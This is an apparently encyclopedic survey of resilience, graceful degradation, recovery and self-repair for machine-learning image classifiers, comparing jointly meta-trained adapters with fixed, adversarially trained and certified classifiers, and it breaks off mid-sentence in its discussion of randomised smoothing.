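# Resilience, recovery and self-repair as design goals for machine-learning classifiers

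## What resilience means for a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might match a photograph to a diagnosis, or label a camera frame "pedestrian" or "cyclist" and a message "harmful" or "harmless". A machine-learning classifier gets its rule from labelled examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. Hospitals, car makers and online services use such classifiers where errors can hurt people, and the conditions of use usually change after development. Memory chips fail, attackers tamper with inputs, and cameras and patients change. Resilience, in the broad sense, covers how much performance a classifier keeps when such problems occur, how safely it fails, how it regains its performance and whether it does better the next time.

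Machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "resilience" from disaster planning and from research on dependable computers, and they use it in conflicting senses. One example will illustrate the terms needed to compare those senses. A dermatology clinic photographs skin lesions, and a classifier assigns each photograph to one of three classes: mole, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or keratosis (a harmless, wart-like growth). The clinic and its figures are invented.

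### What the classifier outputs

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into positive class scores that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the raw number for class $i$ and $N$ is the number of classes. If a photograph's raw numbers are 2.0 for mole, 1.0 for melanoma and 0.1 for keratosis, the class scores are about 66%, 24% and 10%. The classifier's answer is "mole", and its confidence is the highest score, 66%.

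The formula doesn't ensure that answers given with 66% confidence are right 66% of the time. Because the scores always add up to one, the classifier scores even a photograph of a carpet as some mixture of mole, melanoma and keratosis, possibly with one score close to 100%. According to *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), the main danger with unfamiliar data is that classifiers often make errors on it with high confidence. One way to measure this is to count the errors among answers given with 99% confidence. Another is the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with actual accuracy across all confidence levels.

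### What can disturb it

A disturbance is anything that pushes a classifier away from its normal performance. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) sorts disturbances into faults, adversarial attacks and drift.

A fault is a corruption of the stored weights (the numbers set by training) or of the computation. Physical damage can fix a memory line permanently at 0 or 1, while a dip in the supply voltage may cause a single wrong result and no lasting damage. Attackers can also cause faults. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one region of memory so rapidly that a bit in a neighbouring region flips. The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position, since changing a high-order bit distorts a weight far more than changing a low-order one. At the clinic, a flipped bit could make the classifier call a clear melanoma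 a mole, even though the photograph is ordinary. Many faults never affect the service users receive. In *Resilience*, a set of lectures on dependable computing, Laprie (2007) describes how a fault causes an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, which may then lead to a failure, meaning that users receive incorrect service.

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an input to make the classifier err. The attacker looks for a small change $\varepsilon$ to an image $x$ such that $f(x+\varepsilon) \neq f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier. The hardware still works and the weights stay the same. For example, the classifier may label a melanoma as a mole, though a doctor sees no difference between the original and altered photographs. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute how to change each pixel. An attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs can train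 a substitute model and use it to find the changes, because alterations that mislead one model often mislead another with the same task. Moskalenko and colleagues also count poisoning, the corruption of training data, as an attack. Poisoning is a particular worry for classifiers that keep learning after deployment.

Conditions can also change without anyone intending harm. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier receives in use and the data it was trained on. If the clinic buys a camera with warmer colours, the photographs change but the right diagnosis for each lesion does not. If family doctors start referring their suspicious cases to the clinic, the share of melanomas may rise from 2% to 10%. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes over time. For example, dermatologists may revise their criteria so that a borderline lesion that used to count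 as a mole now counts as a melanoma. If $x$ is the photograph and $y$ the correct label, the new camera changes $P(x)$, the referrals change $P(y)$ and the new criteria change $P(y \mid x)$. Moskalenko and colleagues call all of these drift.

The photographs are the same as before the criteria were revised, so only new labels can reveal the change. These labels arrive after a delay, called the label delay, which is the time between a prediction and learning whether it was right. A biopsy may take weeks, and a lesion that was classified as harmless may never go to a laboratory.

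### The four goals

Robustness is how much performance a classifier keeps while a disturbance of stated type and size acts on it. Suppose the clinic's classifier is right on 90% of ordinary photographs, and on 81% when an attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 1%. It keeps nine tenths of its performance under that attack. Its robustness to a new camera or a flipped bit would need separate tests.

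Graceful degradation means switching to a planned, reduced service instead of giving confident wrong answers. Moskalenko and colleagues describe it as a series of progressively less functional states that engineers set up in advance. If photographs come from an unfamiliar camera, the clinic's software might report only "pigmented lesion" without naming the kind, switch to a simpler model, or hand the case to a dermatologist. Dymond uses the term more loosely, to mean keeping the drop in performance as small as possible as the data move away from the training data. This looser sense overlaps with robustness, and the narrower one is more useful for describing what happens when a classifier is no longer robust.

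The simplest form of graceful degradation is rejection, in which the classifier passes an input to a fallback, such as a human, instead of classifying it. Coverage is the share of inputs that it does classify. If the clinic rejects every photograph with a confidence below 80%, and 150 out of 1,000 photographs fall below that threshold, coverage is 85%. The error rate on the other 850 should be lower than on all 1,000, provided that low-confidence classifications are wrong more often. Rejection doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence. An error rate also means little without the coverage, since a classifier that rejects every input makes no errors.

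Recovery means regaining a stated share of the performance a classifier had before a disturbance. Moskalenko and colleagues use 95% in their tests of adaptation to concept drift, so a classifier that had 90% accuracy would need to get back to 85.5%. An engineer can do this by retraining the model or loading a clean copy of the weights. Recovery that the system starts and carries out without an engineer is called self-repair. One method of self-repair is test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Its characteristic failure is collapse, in which the model comes to predict the same one or few classes whatever the input.

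Improvement means that the classifier performs better, or loses less performance, when a similar disturbance comes again. If the clinic's accuracy falls by 30 points after the first change of camera and by 10 after the next, the classifier has improved. Loading a clean copy of the weights after a memory fault brings recovery but no improvement, because the next flipped bit can do just as much damage.

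A system can do well on one of these goals and badly on another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports case studies on groups of programs that learn by trial and reward. Some recovered well from a disturbed starting position but failed under constant noise, while others worked reliably under noise but could not recover from an unusual start. These systems are not classifiers, so the finding is only a reason for caution about treating a classifier's good score on one goal as evidence that it meets the others.

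### Four stages and a curve

The usual way of putting the goals in order comes from disaster planning. The National Research Council's *Disaster Resilience* (2012), a report of the US National Academies, defines resilience as the ability to prepare and plan for adverse events, absorb them, recover from them and adapt to them more successfully. Its authors had tornadoes, floods and wildfires in mind. Moskalenko and colleagues read the definition as four stages of response and apply them to AI:

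- **Prepare.** Engineers simulate disturbances, install detectors, remove known weaknesses and keep backups. The clinic tries out its classifier on photographs from several cameras.
- **Absorb.** The system takes the blow with as little loss as possible and, where loss is unavoidable, gives up its less important services first. Robustness and graceful degradation both belong here.
- **Recover.** Lost performance comes back as quickly and cheaply as possible.
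- **Adapt.** The system changes so that it handles the next disturbance better, which is the goal of improvement.

The National Research Council wrote about communities, where people do the recovering and adapting. Applying its ideas to software leaves open whether a classifier should recover and adapt by itself.

A resilience curve plots performance against time before, during and after a disturbance. It starts level, falls when the disturbance strikes, may stay low for a while, and then rises to the old level, a lower one or a higher one. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Bruneau and colleagues, who in 2003 plotted the service quality of infrastructure over time and measured the loss of resilience as the area of the triangular dip. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) reasonably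 recommends the name "performance curve" because the vertical axis shows performance, but the older name is still common.

For a classifier, the horizontal axis usually shows the amount of data instead of hours. In one example, the clinic tracks its classifier over 100 batches of photographs. Accuracy starts at 90%. The new camera arrives after batch 20, and accuracy drops at once to 60%. Ten batches pass before anyone reacts. Retraining then raises accuracy in a straight line back to 90% over the next 20 batches.

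| Measure | Definition | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Deepest drop below normal performance | 30 points |
| Response time | Time from the disturbance to the start of repair | 10 batches |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of repair to the required level | 20 batches to full recovery, 17 to the 95% mark |
| Rapidity | Slope of the climb; on average, attenuation divided by time to full recovery | 1.5 points per batch |
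| Performance loss | Area between the normal level and the curve | 600 points × batches |

The resilience index puts depth and duration into one number. It is the area under the resilience curve divided by the area under normal performance over the same period. Since one curve records only one event, Moskalenko and colleagues average the ratio over several:

$$R = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{\int_0^{T_c} C_e(t)\,dt}{\int_0^{T_c} C_{\text{nominal}}(t)\,dt}$$

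$C_e(t)$ is the performance at time $t$ around event $e$, and $C_{\text{nominal}}(t)$ is the normal performance. $E$ is the set of disturbances, and $|E|$ is the number of them. $T_c$ is the control period, which the engineer chooses from an estimate of the usual time between disturbances. For the clinic's single event, the area under normal performance is 90 × 100 = 9,000 and the lost area is 600, so the index is 8,400 / 9,000, or about 0.93. A drop of only 10 points that lasted 60 batches would give the same index.

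### Rival senses of the word

Would the clinic's classifier, which fell to 60% and came back, count as resilient? The answer depends on whose definition one takes.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, uses "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance, meaning that the system continues to operate although a fault or an error has occurred. It counts adversarial inputs and unfamiliar operating conditions as faults. Its diagram shows a normal domain of operation inside a wider domain where robustness keeps the classifier working. Resilience applies only in the zone beyond that, where the classifier fails but monitors or backup components keep the whole system from failing. It is therefore a property of the system around the classifier. By this standard, the clinic passes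 if a monitor caught the strange photographs and a dermatologist took over, even if the classifier never recovered.

Delseny and colleagues note that dependability research has a different definition, which goes back to Laprie. In 2007 he observed that computer scientists had used "resilient" for more than thirty years, mostly to mean "fault-tolerant". He proposed instead that resilience is the persistence of dependability in the face of changes, and that dependability is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The changes may take seconds or years, and they may be unforeseen. Failures may happen, as long as they are not unacceptably frequent or severe. On a strict reading, "justifiably" also requires evidence. An accuracy of 90% after retraining would not be enough if the clinic could give no grounds for trusting the new version.

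A much narrower sense comes from Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, who study decision trees, classifiers that sort an input through a series of threshold questions. They call a classifier stable on an input if no alteration within the attacker's power changes its prediction, and robust on that input if the prediction is also correct. The share of test examples on which a classifier is robust depends, however, on which examples happened to land in the test set. In their illustration, one and the same tree scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another that differs only slightly. Hence a stricter requirement:

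> A classifier is resilient on an input $x$ if it is robust on $x$ and stable on every input in a defined neighbourhood of $x$.

With this measure both test sets score 0.4, so the lucky choice of examples no longer inflates the tree's score. Resilience can never exceed robustness, which can never exceed accuracy. The measure is a useful correction to a security test, but it doesn't include time, so it can't capture recovery or improvement, such as the clinic's return to 90%.

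Moskalenko and colleagues object to this use of "resilience" for robustness against one kind of disturbance. In their sense, a resilient system must withstand disturbances and detect them, degrade gracefully, recover quickly and improve. From here on, "resilience" means the combined ability to withstand a disturbance, degrade gracefully, recover and improve, with detection as a means to these ends. The narrower definitions build in answers to questions engineers still debate, such as whether protection should sit inside the classifier or around it. The broad definition also has a drawback, because calling a classifier resilient is not very informative unless one adds which disturbance it met and which of the four goals it reached. The clinic's classifier has so far shown only recovery.

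### Where the properties should come from

Moskalenko and colleagues think that one classifier can have all four properties if it has the right architecture and training. The opposite approach is to make a classifier robust, verify it and then leave it unchanged in use. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to models that finish learning before they enter service, as a reasonable first step towards certification. Other engineers assume that any classifier will sometimes fail, so they focus on the monitors, simpler models and people around it. Others would let the classifier repair and improve itself during use, using the data it receives.

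## The case for training one classifier for all four goals

Engineers usually protect a classifier against one kind of disturbance at a time. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, protects against attacks. Duplicate neurons protect against memory faults, and retraining corrects for drift. In *Model and Training Method of the Resilient Image Classifier*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2022) argue that these measures are not all compatible, especially when memory and computing time are limited. For instance, a method that detects concept drift better may adapt to it more slowly. They want engineers to design for all four goals together.

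Moskalenko (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System*, adds that ordinary training aims for the best performance under normal conditions, while resilience is a higher-level aim. He proposes to train for resilience directly and let the optimisation find the balance between the defences. Both papers assert the incompatibility more than they demonstrate it, so the case depends on how well the resulting classifiers perform.

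### A classifier built around typical examples

The 2022 classifier is a neural network that consists of several consecutive sections, made from the blocks of ResNet50, a standard image network. Each section turns an image into 64 numbers, called features, and training pushes every feature towards 0 or 1. Each class has a prototype, a typical set of 64 features that the network learns along with its weights, and a spherical boundary around that prototype. A membership score measures how well an image fits a class:

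$$\mu_k(z) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{dist}(z,\bar z_k)}{N\,r_k}$$

Here $z$ stands for the image's features, $\bar z_k$ for the prototype of class $k$, and dist for the squared distance between them. $N$ is 64, and $r_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the sphere. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0 on the boundary and negative outside it.

If the skin clinic used this design with $r_k = 0.25$ for moles, $N r_k$ would be 16. A photograph that differed from the mole prototype in three features would have a membership of 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, and one that differed in 20 features would have a membership of −0.25. A photograph of a carpet could fall outside every class, which can't happen with softmax.

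The classifier reaches its answer in stages:

1. The first section computes the memberships. If the best one exceeds 0.8, the classifier answers at once and skips the remaining sections. This is an early exit.
2. Otherwise the next section tries. The classifier also stops when a further section fails to raise the best membership.
3. If no specific class has passed 0.8 by then, the classifier checks a small set of broader classes, which have prototypes of their own. At the clinic, it might answer "pigmented lesion".
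4. If no broad class passes either, it rejects the image and asks a person for a label.

Training minimises a single weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{compact}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{answers}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{features}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{binary}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong answers. $L_{\text{compact}}$ pulls each image towards its own prototype and away from the others, which leaves a gap that small alterations can't easily cross. The next two terms train the early sections to match the answers and features of the last one. $L_{\text{binary}}$ pushes features towards 0 or 1.

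For repair, the system stores 128 labelled diagnostic images and the classifier's loss (the size of its error) on them. It reruns diagnostic images alongside new ones. Since the stored images never change, a shift in their loss points to damaged weights. A shift of more than 0.01 triggers fine-tuning (brief further training), which aims to bring the difference below 0.001. This needs no new labels, but it can't detect a new camera or an attack, because neither alters the stored images. For concept drift, the system relies on new labels. Once 50 labelled images of one class have fallen inside the sphere of another, it resets the prototypes of the affected classes and relearns them.

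### How the 2022 classifier performed

The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two public collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The broad classes were "animal" and "vehicle" for CIFAR-10 and 20 groups for CIFAR-100. To simulate faults, Moskalenko and colleagues flipped one random bit in a chosen share (the fault rate) of the network's tensors, the arrays that hold its numbers. The undamaged classifier scored 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 89.0% on CIFAR-100. The table gives medians over 1,000 experiments.

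| Fault rate | CIFAR-10: damaged | Recovered | Steps | CIFAR-100: damaged | Recovered | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 12 | 87.9% | 88.9% | 35 |
| 20% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 29 | 87.1% | 88.1% | 55 |
| 30% | 85.2% | 97.1% | 32 | 79.0% | 88.0% | 59 |
| 40% | 80.1% | 92.1% | 49 | 60.0% | 87.0% | 62 |
| 50% | 71.3% | 88.2% | 63 | 55.1% | 85.1% | 70 |
| 60% | 53.2% | 85.1% | 81 | 35.7% | 75.8% | 80 |

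The diagnostic images revealed the faults in every experiment. After fine-tuning, accuracy was at least 95% of the original at fault rates of up to 30% on CIFAR-10 and up to 50% on CIFAR-100.

Reloading a clean copy of the weights would have restored the 99.3%. Fine-tuning has an advantage when a memory cell is permanently stuck, because a fresh copy would suffer the same damage. Moskalenko and colleagues also object that reloading does not spread the information held in vulnerable weights across other neurons. But their experiments don't measure whether a repaired network withstands the next fault better. They concede that the method has no direct mechanism for improvement and that any improvement is a side effect of recovery.

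The broad classes worked well as a fallback on CIFAR-100. At a fault rate of 60%, the damaged classifier got the broad class right 66.5% of the time and the specific class only 35.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, the undamaged classifier was less accurate at choosing between "animal" and "vehicle" (98.0%) than at choosing among the ten specific classes (99.3%). The same was true at fault rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. The specific class determines the broad one (a frog is an animal), so deriving the broad answer from the specific one would have been more accurate in those cases.

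The researchers attacked the classifier with CMA-ES, a search method that needs only the classifier's outputs. It generates altered images, keeps the most damaging ones and produces new variants around them. When the attack could change every pixel by up to 6 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.1% to 68.0%. Precision, the share of the classifier's answers that were right, was still 94.9%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from rejected images rather than wrong answers, which is graceful degradation in the strict sense.

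The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on attacked images, 10% of which were labeled. On CIFAR-10 it needed 18 steps to regain 95% of its performance after changes of one brightness level, 45 after three levels and 111 after six. On CIFAR-100 it needed 37, 45 and 99 steps. To simulate concept drift, the researchers swapped the labels of some classes. Recovery took at most 73 steps on CIFAR-10 and 75 on CIFAR-100 when two classes drifted, and 95 and 97 when three did. Training from scratch took 2,800 to 3,200 steps.

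These savings are large, but each step uses a batch of 128 images, so 95 steps of fully labelled training use about 12,000 labelled images, counting repeats. A clinic that waits weeks for each biopsy would struggle to supply them.

The best evidence for the design comes from tests that removed parts of it. Without the intermediate outputs that make early exits possible, recovery from a 30% fault rate on CIFAR-10 took 151 steps instead of 25, and recovery from a three-level attack took 270 instead of 41. Replacing the prototypes with an ordinary output layer raised the counts to 45 and 83. Early exits also saved computing time on easy images, but the saving shrank as attacks and faults became more severe.

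### Adapters that rehearse recovery

A hospital that already has a working classifier has little use for a special architecture. From 2023 the same researchers also tried freezing the existing network's weights and adding small trainable components called adapters. An adapter sits beside a block of the network and adds a correction to the block's output. Moskalenko attached three adapters to each block. Two of them, the meta-adapters, are trained in advance and then stay fixed, while the third keeps adjusting in use.

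The advance training, called meta-training, is a series of rehearsals. The program picks a type of disturbance, which may be a fault, an attack or a switch to a new classification task, and creates several instances of it. After each one it fine-tunes for a set number of steps and measures performance along the way. It then changes the adapters and meta-adapters so that later rehearsals go better. The goal is the highest expected resilience index:

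$$\max_{\phi,\,\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R_\tau\right], \qquad R_\tau = \frac{1}{P_0\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_\tau(t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a disturbance, $P_0$ is the accuracy before it, and $P_\tau(t)$ is the accuracy after $t$ of the $T$ fine-tuning steps. $\phi$ and $\omega$ are the settings of the adapters and meta-adapters. The formula is the resilience index introduced earlier, with fine-tuning steps in place of time. Because accuracy changes in jumps, ordinary gradient methods can't maximise the index directly. One version of the method minimises the training loss instead. The other uses an evolutionary strategy, which tries small random changes to the settings and their opposites, then moves the settings towards whichever gives the higher index.

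Moskalenko tested the method on ResNet-18, a smaller image network, with CIFAR-10 and 40 fine-tuning steps. The comparison model had the same adapters but was trained only on faults. The "no repair" columns below, calculated from the published accuracies, show the index each model would have had if its accuracy had stayed where it was just after the fault, without fine-tuning.

| Fault rate | Trained on faults only: index | No repair | Meta-trained on all disturbances: index | No repair |
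|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| 30% | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| 50% | 0.883 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| 60% | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.917 | 0.912 |

The meta-trained model has the higher index at every fault rate, by about 5% on average, and its lead grows as the damage worsens. The evolutionary version reached 0.941 at the highest fault rate. But most of the index reflects robustness. Fine-tuning added at most 0.026 to the meta-trained model's score and lowered the other model's score at three of the four fault rates. Rehearsal may have mainly taught the adapters to learn from a few images without losing what they had already learned.

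Under attacks of up to ten brightness levels, the meta-trained model scored 0.897, against 0.821 for adversarially trained adapters. The results for the evolutionary version cast doubt on the attack, because accuracy was higher under the weakest attack (93.5%) than on unaltered images (92.7%). An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent search should never raise accuracy. Either the search was too weak or the measurements were too noisy to establish robustness.

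### A simulated life cycle in dermatology

Moskalenko and Kharchenko (2024), in *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system*, built the adapters into a complete routine for machine-learning operations (MLOps), which covers preparing data and training, deploying and monitoring a model. They argue that developers who know the medicine can concentrate on a model for normal conditions, and a separate team can add the resilience afterwards. Their method combines meta-trained adapters with calibration, in which an added model corrects the classifier's confidence scores so that the classifier rejects the right cases.

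They tested it on DermaMNIST, a public set of skin-lesion images in seven classes. They split the test images into four parts to imitate successive periods of use. After each of the first three parts, they fine-tuned both the model and the conventional pipeline on labels for the 10% of cases where each one's predictions were least certain. The first part had no faults, the next two had a fault rate of 10%, and the last had a fault rate of 15%.

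The researchers counted accuracy in two ways. ACC1 treats a rejected case as an error, and ACC2 leaves rejected cases out. If $C$ of $n$ cases receive a correct answer and the classifier rejects a share $r$, then

$$\text{ACC1} = \frac{C}{n}, \qquad \text{ACC2} = \frac{C}{n(1-r)}, \qquad \text{so}\quad r = 1 - \frac{\text{ACC1}}{\text{ACC2}}$$

| ResNet-18 | Test 0 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
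| Conventional, ACC1 | 0.751 | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.623 |
| Conventional, ACC2 | 0.781 | 0.679 | 0.681 | 0.634 |
| Conventional, share rejected | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Full method, ACC1 | 0.768 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.747 |
| Full method, ACC2 | 0.822 | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| Full method, share rejected | 6.6% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 6.4% |

Out of 1,000 photographs in Test 3, the conventional pipeline would classify 623 correctly, reject 17 and get 360 wrong. The full method would classify 747 correctly, reject 64 and get 189 wrong. That nearly halves the wrong answers, though 189 unflagged errors would still be far too many for clinical use. Overall accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a mix-up between two benign growths.

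Most of the gain under faults came from the adapters, which reached 0.722, 0.737 and 0.739 without calibration. The experiment provides less evidence about recovery, because the full method never fell below 95% of its original accuracy and so, by that standard, had no need to recover. Between Tests 1 and 2 it gained 1.5 points and the conventional pipeline gained 0.7, but the margin of error on each average is up to one point.

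Under attack, the full method scored 0.753, 0.770 and 0.768 in the last three tests, while the conventional pipeline scored 0.683, 0.708 and 0.663. The researchers limited the attack search to ten candidate solutions to save computing time. That is very few when an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values, so these scores don't show how well the classifier would withstand a determined attacker.

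The last experiment switched the classifier to a different medical task and gave it 20 small batches to learn from. Adapters raised the resilience index from 0.68 to 0.80 on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, and from 0.74 to 0.82 on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. The gains were smaller for MedViT-T, a transformer-type network, which rose from 0.66 to 0.71 on BloodMNIST and from 0.71 to 0.74 on PathMNIST. But the rehearsals had already included five-class tasks from both datasets, so neither task was really new to the adapters. Moskalenko's 2023 experiment was a fairer test because it used combinations of CIFAR-100 classes that had not appeared in meta-training. In that experiment, the index rose from 0.933 to 0.981.

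### Versions for small devices

Drones and industrial controllers have little computing power to spare for extra defences. In *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System*, Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov (2024) therefore added gates to the network. These small components select which blocks to run for each image. They meta-trained the network and its gates together, and in use they fine-tuned only the blocks that had run. With ResNet-110, a deeper image network, the best setting cut computation by 39%, from 510 to 312 million operations per image.

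At that setting, the meta-trained network scored 0.988 on the index under faults. The researchers report a 24% improvement, but their baseline is a network with ordinary training, which scored 0.791. The improvement over a network trained on faults, which scored 0.953, is about 4%. Under attack, the meta-trained network scored 0.917, compared with 0.853 for the attack-trained network.

The baseline is hard to interpret. In *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System*, the accuracy of the ordinary network without block-skipping falls from 87% before the faults to 85.1% under them. Without fine-tuning, its index would be about 0.98, but the reported index is 0.774. Fine-tuning may have done far more harm than the faults, or the figures may come from measurements that don't match. Either way, the 24% is a poor guide to how much better the new network withstands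 faults.

*Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system* (Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues, May 2024) applied the adapter method to MobileViT, a network for devices with limited computing power, and added test-time adaptation. On CIFAR-10 with faults, accuracy started at 0.938 and then held at 0.920, 0.930 and 0.929, while the conventional pipeline went from 0.925 to 0.802, 0.837 and 0.829. The attack results need checking because, for two of the four set-ups, all eight accuracies in the last two tests match the fault results to three decimal places. Faults and attacks are very different disturbances, so a copying error is more likely than a coincidence.

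### Does joint training explain the gains?

Unlike their rivals, the meta-trained models are trained both on several kinds of disturbance and to recover from them. Moskalenko partly separated these two differences by testing standard meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks but includes no faults or attacks. At a fault rate of 60%, its index was 0.838, about the same as the 0.831 of the model trained only on faults. Training a model to learn new tasks is therefore not enough. A model trained to recover from faults alone is still missing from the comparison. If such a model did as well under faults as the jointly trained one, joint training would protect against more kinds of disturbance, but no better against any single one.

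The published comparisons also do not measure how a fault-trained model performs under attack, or how an attack-trained model performs under faults. Doing so would directly test the claim that separate defences interfere with each other.

The severity of the simulated faults is also unclear. The 2022 paper defines the fault rate as a share of tensors, the 2023 paper defines it as a share of individual weights, and the DermaMNIST study describes it both ways. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights but several dozen tensors, so a rate of 10% could mean a handful of flipped bits or about a million. The mild accuracy losses suggest the smaller number.

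All five studies, dated 2022 to 2024, come from one research group centred on Sumy State University in Ukraine. They use small public images and simulate every disturbance, and none deployed a classifier. An independent replication with larger images and a stronger attack would add more than another study from the same group.

Other researchers have continued to treat damaged weights as a separate problem. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) changes the training method to make networks tolerate corrupted weights, and *LEAN* (2026) uses the training loss to shape how sensitive a network is to weight errors. *BARE-AI* (2026) builds performance monitors into the hardware to counter deliberate bit flips. A new test of joint training should compare it with specialised defences like these, since the fault-trained adapters of 2023 were a fairly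 weak baseline.

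## The case for a fixed classifier that is made robust and verified before use

A test result applies only to the model that engineers tested. Suppose the skin clinic tests its classifier on 10,000 photographs and measures an accuracy of 90%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. If the classifier fine-tunes itself that night, the 90% applies to a model no longer in use. The new model may be better, but nobody has measured its accuracy. Some engineers therefore end all learning before release and change the weights only when a new version has passed the same checks.

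Delseny and colleagues point to two differences between machine learning and ordinary software that strengthen this argument: a classifier's behavior comes from data rather than written instructions, and its training involves chance. A reviewer can read a changed line of code and work out its effect, but can't do the same with a million slightly changed weights. Fixing the classifier also means that every copy in a fleet of cars behaves alike, engineers can reproduce an error months later, and attackers can't poison the model once it has stopped learning.

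However, the white paper leaves out cybersecurity and most hardware questions. The case for a fixed classifier therefore needs separate evidence that training can make it withstand attacks and that engineers can protect its weights from faults.

### Training against the worst alteration

Adversarial training treats an attack as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

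Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The inner part looks for the alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most while changing no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer part looks for weights that keep the average loss low even so. In practice the training program alternates between the two:

1. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, nudges every value in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$. It repeats this several times.
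2. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then moves on to the next batch.

With ten nudges per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

Small changes to an image can do so much damage because their effects can add up. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A classifier might multiply each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. An attacker who moves every value by 8 of 255 brightness levels, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.02.

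### How robust the best models are

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of published models tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The table shows the most robust model they listed for each setting as of 22 May 2026. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

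| Images | Permitted alteration | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length up to 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Each value by up to 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Each value by up to 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The "total length" of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

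A model with 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but no adversarial training scores 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On RobustBench, the model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), an early success for adversarial training, scores 44.04%. The model that scores 73.71% dates from 2024 and still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on 2 April 2026. Its developers added 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Even so, the attacks succeed on about one in five of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly.

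These scores are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. The defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020) scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack. The jointly trained classifiers of the previous section faced much weaker attacks, so their scores under attack shouldn't be ranked with these.

To keep such overestimates rare, Croce and colleagues restrict which defences may enter. A model must respond to small changes in its input in a way that an attack can use, and it must not use randomness or run an optimisation while it classifies. Defences that break these rules often make the attacker's calculation harder without making the model more robust. The last rule would exclude many classifiers that adapt to their inputs, which suggests that a fixed classifier is also easier to test accurately.

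### A guarantee for a single image

Certified robustness means there is a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size can fool the classifier, including alterations that no attacker has tried. One small network on RobustBench has such a proof for 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, with changes of up to 8/255. It scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so a better attack could lower its score by at most 0.4 points. But its accuracy on unaltered photographs is only 44.73%.

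Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks. Croce and colleagues are generally sceptical of random defences but make an exception for those with provable guarantees, citing the 2019 work by Cohen and colleagues that established the method's standard formula. The software makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each one, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The network classifies all the copies, and the most frequent class becomes the answer.

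A small alteration of the photograph shifts this cloud of noisy copies, but the shifted cloud still largely overlaps the old one. The share of copies in the leading class can therefore fall only so far. If that share is $p$, then no alteration shorter than

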